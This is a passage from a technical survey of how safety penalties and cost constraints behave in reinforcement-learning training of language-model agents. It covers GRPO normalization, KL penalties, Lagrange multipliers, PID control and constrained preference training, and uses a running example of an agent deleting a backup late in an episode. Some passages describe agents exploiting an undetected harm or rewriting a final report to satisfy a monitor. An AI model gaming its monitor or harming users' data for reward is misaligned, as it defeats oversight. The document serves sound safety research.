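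The third test used grade-school mathematics problems. The model's main reward was for short answers, with correctness and two formatting rules as constraints. Standardizing the signals before combining them, rather than after, raised correctness from 64.0 to 71.2 percent with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 75.1 to 80.2 percent at 3 billion and from 73.1 to 88.7 percent at 7 billion. The largest model's answers averaged 257 tokens when the signals were standardized first and 120 when they were combined first, so combining first had apparently shortened the answers by sacrificing correctness.

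*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar remedy without constraints. With two outputs and two yes-or-no rewards, plain GRPO gives the better output an advantage of +0.71 whether it wins on one reward or both. GDPO standardizes each reward separately, which gives +0.71 for winning on one and +1.41 for winning on both. It then standardizes the sum over the whole batch, because training occasionally failed to converge without this step. This step brings back a milder coupling between the rewards, since a larger weight on one shrinks the others throughout the batch. The paper also warns that weights may fail when one reward is much easier to earn than another, and recommends granting the easier reward only when the harder condition is met. In the running example, the agent would earn its point for finishing only if the backup was intact.

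### A test on harmful requests

Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, measured the cancellation in safety training. A 2-billion-parameter vision-language model learned to decline harmful requests, with a limit of 10 percent on harmful help and another of 10 percent on refusing legitimate requests. A second model scored each response. If $p$ is the scored probability that a response gives harmful help, the reward on a harmful prompt is

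$$1 - p - \nu p = 1 - (1+\nu)p$$

Dividing by the standard deviation within the group cancels the factor $1+\nu$. In the experiment, the multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but harmful responses on new prompts were at least as common as without any limit.

Han also found that the scorer overestimated the refusal rate on legitimate prompts, giving 18 percent where the labeled rate was 2 percent. This raised the multiplier on refusals, which pushed the model to refuse less. A correction fitted to a few hundred labeled responses removed most of this error. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses to adversarial prompts, averaged over three training runs.

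| How the advantages are scaled | No limits | Limits, uncorrected scores | Limits, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward standardized in the group (standard GRPO) | 8.9 | not in the three-run comparison | 10.2 |
| No division | 13.1 | 11.9 | 6.1 |
| Each signal standardized first | 8.9 | 7.6 | 4.8 |

The paper's main result is that harm fell from 8.9 percent under standard GRPO to 4.8 percent with both repairs. Limits with uncorrected scores reduced it only to 7.6 percent, so the further drop to 4.8 comes from correcting the scores. The last column shows the effect of normalization. With the same limits and scores, harm falls from 10.2 percent to 6.1 or 4.8 percent once the multiplier can take effect. Standardizing over the batch didn't solve the problem. In a single run per setting, harm was 8.3 percent without limits and 7.5 percent with corrected limits, a difference within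 the noise.

The experiment confirms that the division cancels a safety multiplier. Because the model wrote single responses of at most 384 tokens, the experiment couldn't test whether a harm has any added effect when it comes late in an episode. The algebra is the same whenever the harm occurs, since GRPO standardizes one total reward per episode.

### Why developers normalize anyway

Removing the division by the standard deviation has drawbacks. In Han's runs without limits, the model gave harmful responses 13.1 percent of the time with unscaled advantages and 8.9 percent with standard GRPO. Smaller updates are a likely reason, since the models trained with unscaled advantages also stayed closer to the original. On a tool-calling task, Liu, Dong and colleagues found that GRPO without the standard deviation matched their own method on correctness but failed to converge on the reward for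 proper formatting.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) explains the benefit of dividing by the standard deviation as an adaptive step size, with larger updates for prompts whose rewards hardly vary and smaller ones for prompts whose rewards vary a lot. Prompts that rarely lead to harm get the larger updates. In the group of eight successes with a penalty of 1, the deletion's advantage would be −0.875 without the division, about a third of −2.65. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that removing the division shrinks such an advantage by nearly a factor of 3 at a group size of 8, and by up to a factor of 10 for groups of 64 to 128.

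*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) tested how much this matters over a whole run, using a simulation of 6,000 prompts, each with one adjustable parameter. GRPO devoted 17.0 percent of its total update to prompts with success rates below 10 or above 90 percent, compared with 14.3 percent for Dr. GRPO. The difference is modest, partly because many groups on such prompts have no variation in reward.

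The division amplifies errors in the update along with the penalty. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of agent training, proves that a lower bound on the error in GRPO's update for a prompt is inversely proportional to the variance of that prompt's rewards. In the running example, the division triples both the push against the deletion and the misplaced blame on the harmless turns around it. A developer who drops the division can get the same push by raising the deletion penalty from 1 to about 3. This also triples the misplaced blame, but only in groups with a deletion, and a formatting slip penalized by 0.01 still has little effect.

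## KL penalties that grow with trajectory length

The reward for a language model often includes another term, which adds up over every token. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one model's probabilities are from another's. Developers subtract a KL penalty to keep the policy near a reference model, usually the version from before reinforcement learning. A policy that maximizes only a learned reward model may otherwise exploit that model's errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The reward at token $t$ becomes

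$$\tilde r_t = -\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + \begin{cases} R & \text{at the last token} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $R$ is the score for the whole episode and $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. A safety penalty can be part of $R$ or fall on the token where the harm occurs.

When KL averages 0.01 nats per token, the policy typically gives the tokens it writes about 1 percent more probability than the reference does. With $\beta = 0.01$, the KL penalty is 0.0001 per token, which adds up to 0.05 over 500 tokens and 1.0 over 10,000. The 10,000-token total equals the penalty for deleting the backup in the running example, but it would be misleading to conclude that KL overwhelms safety penalties in long episodes.

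### The optimum doesn't depend on length

A penalty of 1.0 on every episode changes the totals from 1 and 0 to 0 and −1, so the difference between leaving the backup alone and deleting it is still 1.

The same holds for the best possible policy. Without discounting, charging KL at every token is equivalent to charging it once for the complete output, as Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) note in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, give the policy that maximizes the expected score minus this charge:

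$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\left(R(y)/\beta\right)$$

where $y$ is the complete output. If the agent always finishes the task, the odds of a clean episode are

$$\frac{P^*(\text{clean})}{P^*(\text{deletion})} = \frac{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{clean})}{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{deletion})} \times e^{1/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 0.01$, the penalty multiplies the odds by $e^{100}$, or about $3 \times 10^{43}$, whether the episode has 500 tokens or 10,000.

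Avoiding the deletion also adds very little KL divergence. If the reference deletes the backup in one in ten of the episodes where it holds the rights, a policy that never deletes it but is otherwise identical has a divergence of $-\log 0.9 \approx 0.105$ nats. The resulting KL term is about 0.001, far below the penalty of 1. The other 100 nats in the example come from changes unrelated to the deletion.

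Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q\**, derive where in an episode the optimal policy departs from the reference:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

where $V^*$ is the best achievable value after KL charges. The policy departs only where an action changes the outlook. In the example, that is mainly at turn 40. The odds of taking the deletion rights at turn 10 fall only by a factor of 0.9, because the optimal policy can hold the rights and still leave the backup alone.

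*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) splits the KL of a response into one part for the agent's choice of action and another for how it words that action. If different wordings of an action lead to the same reward and next state, the best policy keeps the reference's wording, so the second part adds nothing to the penalty. This doesn't hold if the reward depends on particular tokens or the discount depends on the response's length.

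These results assume perfect optimization. An agent's tools also respond partly at random, and the policy can't change those probabilities, so the formula for complete outputs doesn't apply exactly. The corresponding rule for single actions still applies. The optimal policy gives each action a probability proportional to the reference's probability times the exponential of the action's value divided by $\beta$. When two actions are compared, KL penalties that are the same after both cancel here too.

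### Where the sum still causes trouble

In actual training, the KL total varies between episodes, which adds noise to the advantages. When the policy stays close to the reference, the variance of the per-token log ratio is about twice its mean, so a mean of 0.01 nats gives a standard deviation of about 0.14 nats. If tokens vary independently, the standard deviation of the sum is 14 nats over 10,000 tokens and 3.2 nats over 500. With $\beta = 0.01$, this adds noise of 0.14 to the longer episode's return, which is small next to the safety penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the same drift from the reference, the noise is 1.4, which is larger than the safety penalty.

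Subtracting the group average removes the part of the KL penalty that all episodes share but not this noise, and dividing by the standard deviation then rescales the noise along with the deletion penalty. In the earlier group of eight successes, the one episode with a deletion had an advantage of −2.65. Adding the KL penalties before normalization changes that to about −2.5 at $\beta = 0.01$ and −0.6 at $\beta = 0.1$. The effect is worse in a group without deletions, because the episodes then differ only in their KL penalties, and normalization scales those differences up to full-sized advantages.

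Differences in length don't cancel either. If a careful agent uses another 2,000 tokens to check which files are backups, its KL penalty grows by 0.2 at the example's average rate. Until training removes the unnecessary drift, the KL penalty also penalizes length.

A critic has to predict the KL charges as well. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) raised this problem in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*. Leaving out the expectation over future tokens, the value of an action at token $t$ is

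$$Q_t = \gamma^{T-t}R - \beta\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{k-t}\,\text{KL}_k$$

They argued that unless $\gamma$ is large enough, the values of early actions mainly reflect future KL penalties instead of the final score. With $\gamma$ = 0.999 per token, the penalty for a deletion at turn 40 counts for only 0.0025 at the end of turn 10, while the later KL penalties add up to 0.1, 40 times as much. Without discounting, the deletion penalty counts for 1 and the KL penalties for 0.8.

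Their experiment provides only indirect support. They trained models to write prompts for a sentiment classifier. As the prompts grew from 5 to 20 tokens, accuracy fell from 90.5 to 65.2 percent with an earlier method that has a delayed reward and a KL penalty, and from 92.6 to 80.9 percent with their own method, which scores individual tokens. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the KL penalty from that of the delayed reward, and they didn't tune either method for longer prompts.

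Setting $\gamma = 1$ solves the discounting problem, and Brown and colleagues always do this for language models. But the KL penalty still makes the critic's task harder. At the end of turn 10, the correct prediction is now about 0.1 if the agent holds the deletion rights and 0.2 if it doesn't, instead of 0.9 and 1. The difference is the same, but KL lowers each prediction by 0.8, and this amount changes whenever the policy does. A critic that lags behind these changes can easily miss a difference of 0.1.

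KL can also outweigh the penalty at the optimum if safe behavior requires many departures from the reference. Suppose the agent is safe only if it asks for confirmation in each of 50 turns, and the reference does so with probability 13.5 percent per turn. A safe episode then has a probability of about $e^{-100}$ under the reference, which cancels the factor of $e^{100}$ from the penalty. The required KL grows with length in this case, so with 100 such turns the penalty would have to be twice as large.

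*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) makes a related argument about models that learn from majority votes among their own answers. Every departure from the reference model adds to the KL penalty, so changing only the final answer adds less than changing the whole line of reasoning. The argument is qualitative, but it suggests a risk for safety training. If a monitor relies on the agent's final report, rewriting the report may add far less KL than behaving differently for 50 turns.

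### Long text and short decisions

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, analyze how the KL charge differs between writing and deciding. Their model of reasoning alternates between writing a solution attempt and deciding whether to stop or try again. An attempt of $L$ tokens adds $L$ log ratios to the KL charge, while a decision adds one:

$$d_{\text{text}} = \sum_{j=1}^{L}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_j \mid s_j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_j \mid s_j)} \sim O(L), \qquad d_{\text{decision}} \sim O(1)$$

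If each token's log ratio is about the same size, a 200-token attempt incurs 200 times the KL penalty of a one-token decision, even though the reward gives both the same advantage. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty strongly constrains how the model writes but constrains its decisions relatively little.

This is encouraging for a safety penalty on a short decision, such as whether to delete a file, because the KL penalty on that choice does not grow with the length of the episode. The estimated return from the choice can still include KL penalties on later text, which total 0.2 for the 2,000 tokens after turn 40, but these cancel if both options lead to similar text. The analysis is less encouraging for safe behavior that consists of long text, such as a detailed explanation of risks that the reference model would leave out.

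The $O(L)$ growth of the penalty also depends on the policy departing from the reference throughout the text. As the split between action and wording shows, the best policy may not need to. The paper's experiments don't test this, because they compare reinforcement learning with supervised training on multiplication problems, not runs with and without a KL penalty. On the hardest problems, a 3-digit number times a 9-digit one, reinforcement learning reached 34 percent accuracy and supervised training reached 0. The model trained by reinforcement learning kept rejecting 40 to 60 percent of its wrong answers, while the supervised one almost stopped rejecting them. These results fit the idea that reinforcement learning improves decisions.

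### When the reference is unsafe

KL can help or hurt safety, depending on what the reference policy does in the same situation. The table gives the optimal policy's deletion rate with a penalty of 1, using the odds formula above.

| Reference deletes the backup in | $\beta = 0.01$ | $\beta = 0.2$ | $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent of episodes | almost never | 0.0007 percent | 0.04 percent |
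| 10 percent | almost never | 0.07 percent | 3.9 percent |
| 99 percent | almost never | 40 percent | 97 percent |

A strong KL penalty pulls the policy back toward deletion if the reference is unsafe, but away from it if the reference is safe, which can protect against harms that the reward doesn't penalize. Suppose deleting the backup raises the score by 0.02 and the monitor doesn't detect it. With $\beta = 0.01$, the optimal policy deletes the backup in 0.7 percent of episodes if the reference does so in 0.1 percent, but in 45 percent if the reference does so in 10 percent. Without the KL penalty, the optimal policy would always delete it.

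The KL penalty's effect on a late harm depends on how the reference policy behaves after 40 turns. A developer may have made the reference safe in short conversations without checking whether it stays safe through a long task. If it doesn't, the same KL penalty can support safe behavior early in the episode and work against it later.

### In the reward, in the loss, or left out

GRPO normally puts the KL penalty directly in the loss instead of the reward. The advantages then contain no KL, so it can't add noise to them, distort their normalization or complicate a critic's predictions. The penalty at each token still pulls the policy toward the reference policy. If the loss averages over tokens, the balance between this pull and the advantage doesn't change with trajectory length.

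The disadvantage is that the usual implementation doesn't optimize the intended objective. Two common estimates of the KL at a token are

$$\text{K1} = -\log q_t, \qquad \text{K3} = q_t - 1 - \log q_t, \qquad q_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Both have the correct average, but the gradient of an estimate needn't be an estimate of the gradient. Tang and Munos show that K1 in the loss has an average gradient of zero, so it adds noise without restraining the policy. K3, the version in GRPO, gives the gradient of the KL with the two models swapped. For a single choice, this leads to a different optimum:

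$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{z - R(y)}$$

where the constant $z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the reference deletes the backup 10 percent of the time and $\beta = 0.2$, the deletion rate is 1.7 percent instead of 0.07. The penalty still works, but its effect is no longer exponential. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) confirms the results for both estimates and adds that half the squared log ratio has the correct gradient but the wrong average.

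A correct gradient at each token still captures only part of the effect over a sequence, because an early token also changes how much KL comes later. Putting KL in the reward accounts for this, but the advantages then include the summed penalties. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, recommends putting KL in the reward for agents that learn turn by turn, and treats the penalty as optional.

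*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared placing the KL estimators in the reward and in the loss, using two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters trained on mathematics with answers of at most 1,024 tokens. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss were both stable, while K1 in the loss was often unstable and K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse. At $\beta = 0.05$, K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss by an average relative gain of 6 percent on mathematics and 19 percent on science questions with one model, and by 16 and 4 percent with the other. Both stable methods gave better results at lower values of $\beta$. The answers were short and the rewards had no safety penalty, so the advantage of K1 in the reward may not carry over to long agent episodes.

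Another option is to keep KL in the reward but divide it by the episode's length. In the example, the penalty would then be 0.0001 at any length, but the pull toward the reference model would be 20 times weaker per token in a 10,000-token episode than in a 500-token one. As with an average safety cost, the agent could also reduce the penalty by adding text that the reference model would have written anyway. Dividing the entire GRPO loss by length, by contrast, shrinks the KL term and the advantages together.

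Setting $\beta$ to 0 removes the problem. *DAPO* dropped the KL term because a model that learns long reasoning has to move far from its starting point. Together AI's coding agent, DeepSWE, was also trained without a KL loss. In setups like these, a KL penalty can't be the reason an agent learns little from a late penalty.

However, leaving KL out can make training less stable. Large training runs often let the policy move ahead of the copies that collect episodes. When Shah and colleagues did this on a number puzzle, training without KL became unstable, while either stable placement of the KL penalty with $\beta = 0.005$ prevented the problem. They note that regularly resetting the reference to the current policy can close the performance gap between training with and without KL. But if the policy has already become less safe late in its episodes, resetting the reference preserves that behavior.

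## Separate cost critics and Lagrange multipliers

When a penalty is part of the reward, discounting shrinks it, normalization rescales it and KL penalties add noise to it. A developer can avoid some of this by recording the harm as a separate cost and setting a limit on that cost. Training then adjusts the weight of the cost until the agent meets the limit.

### The constrained problem and its Lagrangian

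With a single cost, a CMDP asks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\theta J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) \le d$$

where $J_R$ is the expected return, $J_C$ the expected total cost of an episode and $d$ the limit. The Lagrangian folds the limit into the objective:

$$\max_\theta \min_{\nu \ge 0}\; J_R(\theta) - \nu\,\big(J_C(\theta) - d\big)$$

If a policy exceeds the limit, a larger $\nu$ can make its score as low as one likes, so it can't be the solution. If the cost is below the limit, the minimum is at $\nu = 0$ and only the reward counts. Training approaches the solution gradually. It improves the policy for the current $\nu$, measures the average cost $\hat J_C$, and moves the multiplier with a step size $\alpha$:

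$$\nu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \nu + \alpha(\hat J_C - d)\big)$$

At any given moment $\nu$ is a penalty weight, but the developer chooses the limit $d$ instead of the weight. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that nobody can work out the right weight for a desired level of safety before training. A limit also suits safety because reducing cost below a certain level usually doesn't make a system meaningfully safer.

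They discuss the objection that a badly designed cost function still produces an unsafe agent, so constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want. They reply that developers can learn costs from human data, just as they learn rewards. They expect a rule such as "do not physically strike a human" to transfer between tasks better than a reward does.

### One round of PPO-Lagrangian

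PPO-Lagrangian applies this idea to PPO. Suppose that deleting the backup frees disk space the agent needs. When the agent holds the deletion rights, it finishes the task every time it deletes the backup and 70 percent of the time when it doesn't. As before, it takes the rights in half of its episodes and deletes the backup in one of ten of those. The limit is 0.02 deletions per episode, and nothing is discounted. A round of training then has six steps:

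1. The agent runs a batch of episodes, and the training code records a reward and a cost at every step. The average cost is 0.05.
2. One critic learns to predict future reward and another to predict future cost. Just before turn 40, if the agent holds the rights, accurate critics predict 0.73 and 0.1.
3. GAE computes a reward advantage $A_R$ and a cost advantage $A_C$ for each action. On average these are +0.27 and +0.9 for the deletion, and −0.03 and −0.1 for leaving the backup alone. A positive cost advantage means more harm than usual.
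4. The code combines the two. OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, uses $(A_R - \nu A_C)/(1+\nu)$.
5. PPO updates the policy with this combined advantage in its usual clipped objective.
6. The code compares the average cost with the limit and adds $0.03\alpha$ to $\nu$.

OmniSafe updates $\nu$ before it updates the policy, so the policy update uses the new value. The table shows the combined advantages for several values of $\nu$.

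| $\nu$ | Deletes the backup | Leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.27 | −0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.32 | +0.04 |
| 9 | −0.78 | +0.09 |

Without a multiplier, training encourages the deletion. The two choices break even at $\nu = 0.3$, the amount the deletion adds to the chance of success. A developer using a fixed penalty would have to know this number, but $\nu$ rises past it automatically as long as the measured cost stays above the limit. Dividing by $1+\nu$ stops the updates from growing with the multiplier, but at $\nu = 9$ this shrinks the reward advantage to a tenth of its original size.

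The search can be slow. With a plain gradient step and $\alpha = 0.05$, a gap of 0.03 raises $\nu$ by 0.0015 per round, so $\nu$ takes 200 rounds to reach 0.3. Rare harms also make the measurement noisy. If each round has 20 episodes, 36 percent of rounds contain no deletion, and $\nu$ falls in those rounds. Once the average cost drops below 0.02, $\nu$ declines, so training allows deletions again up to that limit instead of driving them to zero.

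### Constrained Policy Optimization and Safety Gym

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) tries to respect the limit at every update instead of approaching it over many rounds. It approximates the reward and the cost as linear functions of the parameters near the current policy $\theta_k$, then solves

$$\max_\theta\ g^\top(\theta-\theta_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta_k) + b^\top(\theta-\theta_k) \le d, \quad D_{\text{KL}} \le \delta$$

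where $g$ and $b$ are the estimated gradients of reward and cost and $\delta$ limits how far the policy may move. The solution implies a penalty coefficient, which CPO calculates from scratch each time. In principle the agent therefore stays near the limit throughout training. In practice this depends on $b$, which comes from the same kind of cost advantage estimates as in PPO-Lagrangian.

Ray and colleagues compared these methods on OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated tasks in which a robot reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box. A step has a cost of 1 if the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a hazard zone or touching a fragile vase, and 0 otherwise. They used 18 environments, combining three robots, three tasks and two hazard densities. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, and the limit was an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode.

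The results below are averages over three training runs per environment, scaled so that ordinary PPO scores 1. Excess cost is how far the cost is above the limit at the end of training. The cost rate is the average cost per step over all of training, so it includes harm done while learning. TRPO is a predecessor of PPO.

| Method | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
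| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The multiplier removed nearly all the excess cost, while CPO failed to fully meet the limit in virtually every environment. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors. A multiplier can correct for such errors because it keeps rising as long as the measured cost is too high. CPO's coefficient doesn't carry over from one update to the next, so a recurring error never builds up into a correction. However, Ray and colleagues tuned the settings by hand and warn that the results don't show the best each method could do.

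Constraining the robots for safety greatly reduced their task performance. Some loss is expected, since the unconstrained robots got part of their return by driving through hazards. But with the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 0.00 and an excess cost of 0.02, so it met the limit without accomplishing anything. With the simplest robot, its return was 35 percent of PPO's.

These tasks are also an easy case for a cost critic. Unsafe steps are common (the limit allows 25 per episode) and can happen at any time, so the critic has plenty of examples. An agent that makes one deletion near the end of every twentieth episode gives the critic far fewer.

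### Oscillation and PID control

The ordinary multiplier is a running sum of past gaps between cost and limit, so it is slow to reverse. Suppose the limit is 0.02 and the cost exceeds it by 0.03 for 20 rounds. The gaps add up to 0.6, and the sum peaks just as the cost reaches the limit. The multiplier keeps penalizing cost after that, and the agent becomes more cautious than it needs to be. Since the cost can't fall below zero, each round can subtract at most 0.02 from the sum, so removing the 0.6 takes at least 30 rounds. By then the agent may have begun deleting backups again.

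Engineers deal with the same problem in thermostats and cruise control by using proportional–integral–derivative (PID) control, which adds two terms to the running sum. If $e_k = \hat J_C^{(k)} - d$ is the gap in round $k$ and $I_k = \max(0, I_{k-1} + e_k)$ is the running sum, the multiplier becomes

$$\nu_k = \max\Big(0,\ K_P\,e_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D \max\big(0,\ \hat J_C^{(k)} - \hat J_C^{(k-1)}\big)\Big)$$

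where the three constants $K$ set the strength of each term. The proportional term responds to the current gap and disappears when the gap closes. The derivative term responds when the cost starts to rise, before it passes the limit. On Safety Gym, this small change made training noticeably more stable.

All three terms use averages over a round of training. PID control can therefore react to a rising rate of deletions from one round to the next, but it doesn't help the agent foresee at turn 10 what will happen at turn 40.

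### What a separate cost changes for a late harm

The most direct benefit of a separate cost critic is that the cost can have its own discount factor $\gamma_c$ and GAE $\lambda$. A developer can then keep a short horizon for the reward, where it reduces noise, and a long one for the cost.

The cost critic's prediction is also easier to learn because its target excludes the noise from the task reward. Suppose success were a coin flip, unrelated to whether the agent deletes the backup. After the agent takes the rights, a return that includes the penalty would have a variance of 0.25 from the task and 0.09 from the deletion. The cost alone has a variance of 0.09, so a critic needs only about a quarter as many episodes to estimate its average equally well. The task noise comes back when the code combines the advantages, but by then the critic has learned its prediction. GRPO keeps this separation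 only if the code standardizes reward and cost before combining them, as the driving tests by Girgis and colleagues showed.

The third benefit is that $\nu$ can rise until the limit is met, whatever scale the developer gave the cost. But $\nu$ multiplies every cost advantage by the same number, so it can't single out late turns or the states in which the agent holds deletion rights. In the running example, the signal against deleting the backup stays 18 times as strong as the one against taking the rights at turn 10, however large $\nu$ becomes. If the monitor sometimes flags harmless file operations at turn 3, the multiplier amplifies these false alarms as well.

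A cost critic doesn't solve the shortage of examples either, and the shortage gets worse as the agent learns to avoid deletions. When the agent just meets the limit of 0.02, two-thirds of 20-episode rounds contain no deletion. Ray and colleagues describe this as a fundamental restriction of methods that learn only from fresh episodes, which must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

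Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, replace the single multiplier with a weight that depends on the agent's situation. They add the cost so far in the episode to a critic's forecast of future cost. If $C$ is this total, they multiply the reward at that step by

$$f(C) = \frac{b^d}{b^d - 1}\left(1 - b^{\,C-d}\right)$$

With $b = 3$ and $d = 25$, the weight is nearly 1 at a total cost of 20, 0.67 at 24, 0 at 25 and −2 at 26. The reward therefore keeps its value until the episode's total cost is close to the limit, then quickly turns into a penalty. The paper reports a better overall balance of performance and safety than several earlier methods.

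The formula fits tasks with positive rewards at most steps. If an agent earns its only reward at turn 50, there is no reward to reweight at turn 10. Zhang and Guo also cap the forecast at $d$, so before any cost has occurred, an expected harm can cancel the current reward but not make it negative. In the running example, the method would turn the success at turn 50 into a loss after a deletion. That loss would then have to propagate back to the deletion from turn 50, even further than from turn 40.

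### Two measures of the same cost

Many implementations measure the cost in one way to move $\nu$ and in another to update the policy. Ray and colleagues define both the return and the cost limit without discounting, but don't report the discount factor behind their advantages. Software libraries make the difference easier to see:

- OmniSafe moves $\nu$ by the average total cost of an episode, then updates the policy with a cost advantage.
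- Safe Policy Optimization's *Lagrangian Methods* does the same and lists a discount factor of 0.99, with separate values of $\lambda$ for reward and cost, both 0.95.
- FSRL, which also offers a PID multiplier, passes a single discount factor and a single $\lambda$ to its PPO-Lagrangian policy.

*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) used OmniSafe with a discount factor of 0.99 for training and an undiscounted episode cost for the multiplier $\nu$. In a 1,000-step episode, a collision at step 900 would count in full toward $\nu$, but its weight at the first step would be about 0.0001 in a cost estimate discounted at 0.99.

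This mismatch is partly useful for late harms. Suppose that in one in ten episodes, the agent schedules the cleanup job at turn 10, gains 0.1 immediately, and the job deletes the backup at turn 40. With a discount of 0.95 per turn, the expected cost from the start is 0.014, which is below the limit of 0.02. If the multiplier $\nu$ were updated on this discounted cost, it would fall to zero while the agent kept destroying backups. The undiscounted cost is 0.1, which is above the limit, so $\nu$ keeps rising.

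The policy still discounts the cost. At turn 10, the deletion has a discounted cost of 0.21, so scheduling it improves the policy's objective until $\nu$ reaches 0.47. Without discounting, a $\nu$ of 0.1 would be enough to deter it. Updating the multiplier thus arrives by trial at a penalty large enough to make up for the delay. Massiani and colleagues calculate a threshold for such a penalty.

Like a larger fixed penalty, this multiplier penalizes immediate harms too heavily. With a discount factor of 0.999 per token, $\nu$ would have to reach about 40, and OmniSafe's formula would cut the reward's weight to 2.4 percent of its original value. An agent might stop learning its task before it stopped scheduling the job. Setting $\gamma_c$ to 1 would remove this problem.

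Even then, $\lambda$ limits how far back an observed cost affects earlier steps. If the cost critic hasn't learned to predict harm at turn 40 from turn 10, a larger $\nu$ mostly increases the penalty on the steps just before the harm.

### From Safe RLHF to constrained preference training

Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2024) was an early use of this approach for language models. As Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) describe it in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, a reward model $r$ learns from comparisons of which response is better, and a cost model $c$ learns from separate comparisons of which is less safe. Training the cost model assumes that people judge response $y_1$ less safe than $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(c(y_1) - c(y_2))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. PPO then maximizes $r - \nu c$ with a KL penalty, while gradient steps adjust the Lagrange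 multiplier $\nu$.

Ideally, no response would have a cost above 0. Du and colleagues explain that this is hard to achieve with neural networks, so Safe RLHF and many later methods limit only the expected cost. Because these learned costs can be negative, unusually harmless responses can offset harmful ones. For example, one response with a cost of 5 and five with a cost of −1 average 0.

Later work mostly tried to avoid the heavy computation of this setup by using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reinforcement learning stage. One method uses the reward and cost models to relabel the pairs. Another swaps the labels when the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe. A third works only if the best value of $\nu$ is known in advance. Du and colleagues first train a model on reward preferences alone, then use it to train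 the constrained model on cost preferences, which reduces the number of trained models from three to two. They report results that match or exceed those of the earlier methods.

Their derivation implies a simple relation between the two optimal policies. If $\pi_r^*$ is the best policy for the reward alone, the best policy for a given $\nu$ is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_r^*(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(-\nu\,c(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

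The methods treat each response as one action with one cost, so a harmful passage counts the same in the first sentence as in the last, as with the KL-regularized optimum in the previous section. They show that two learned signals and a multiplier can work together in a language model, but not whether the cost reaches a decision made 40 turns before the end.

### Limiting the worst moments

Robot control offers evidence from longer episodes. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. SafeVLA (2025) treats the training of such a model as a CMDP. *SafeDojo* (2026) compares SafeVLA with a newer method that has no critics. The newer method collects its reinforcement learning episodes in a world model, a video model that predicts what the robot's camera would show after each movement.

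In SafeDojo, one network scores task progress in the predicted images and another estimates the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step. The cost of an episode is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities:

$$c_i = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{\text{16 highest}} c_{i,t}$$

The method standardizes rewards and costs separately in groups of 16 episodes, as in Constrained GRPO. It adjusts $\nu$ by the difference between the average cost and a limit of 0.2.

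This cost weights late and early contacts equally, and extra harmless steps don't lower it. In a 470-step episode, one certain contact would add 0.002 to an ordinary average but 0.06 to this one. The limit is still lenient toward brief harms, because a certain contact lasting three steps gives a cost of only 0.19. For a single irreversible deletion, a developer would want to use the single highest probability instead of averaging the top 16. Because GRPO gives every step in the episode the same advantage, the method doesn't identify which step caused the contact.

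The comparison used simulated tabletop tasks with obstacles near the target object. Every method started from the same model, trained on collision-free demonstrations. The figures are the percentage of episodes the robot completed without a collision. The Long tasks take the most steps.

| Method | Spatial | Goal | Object | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.5 | 73.5 | 26.0 | 34.0 | 39.0 |
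| PPO, reward only | 28.0 | 73.0 | 27.0 | 31.5 | 39.9 |
| SafeVLA | 34.5 | 79.5 | 35.0 | 31.0 | 45.0 |
| SafeDojo | 51.5 | 78.5 | 49.0 | 34.0 | 53.3 |

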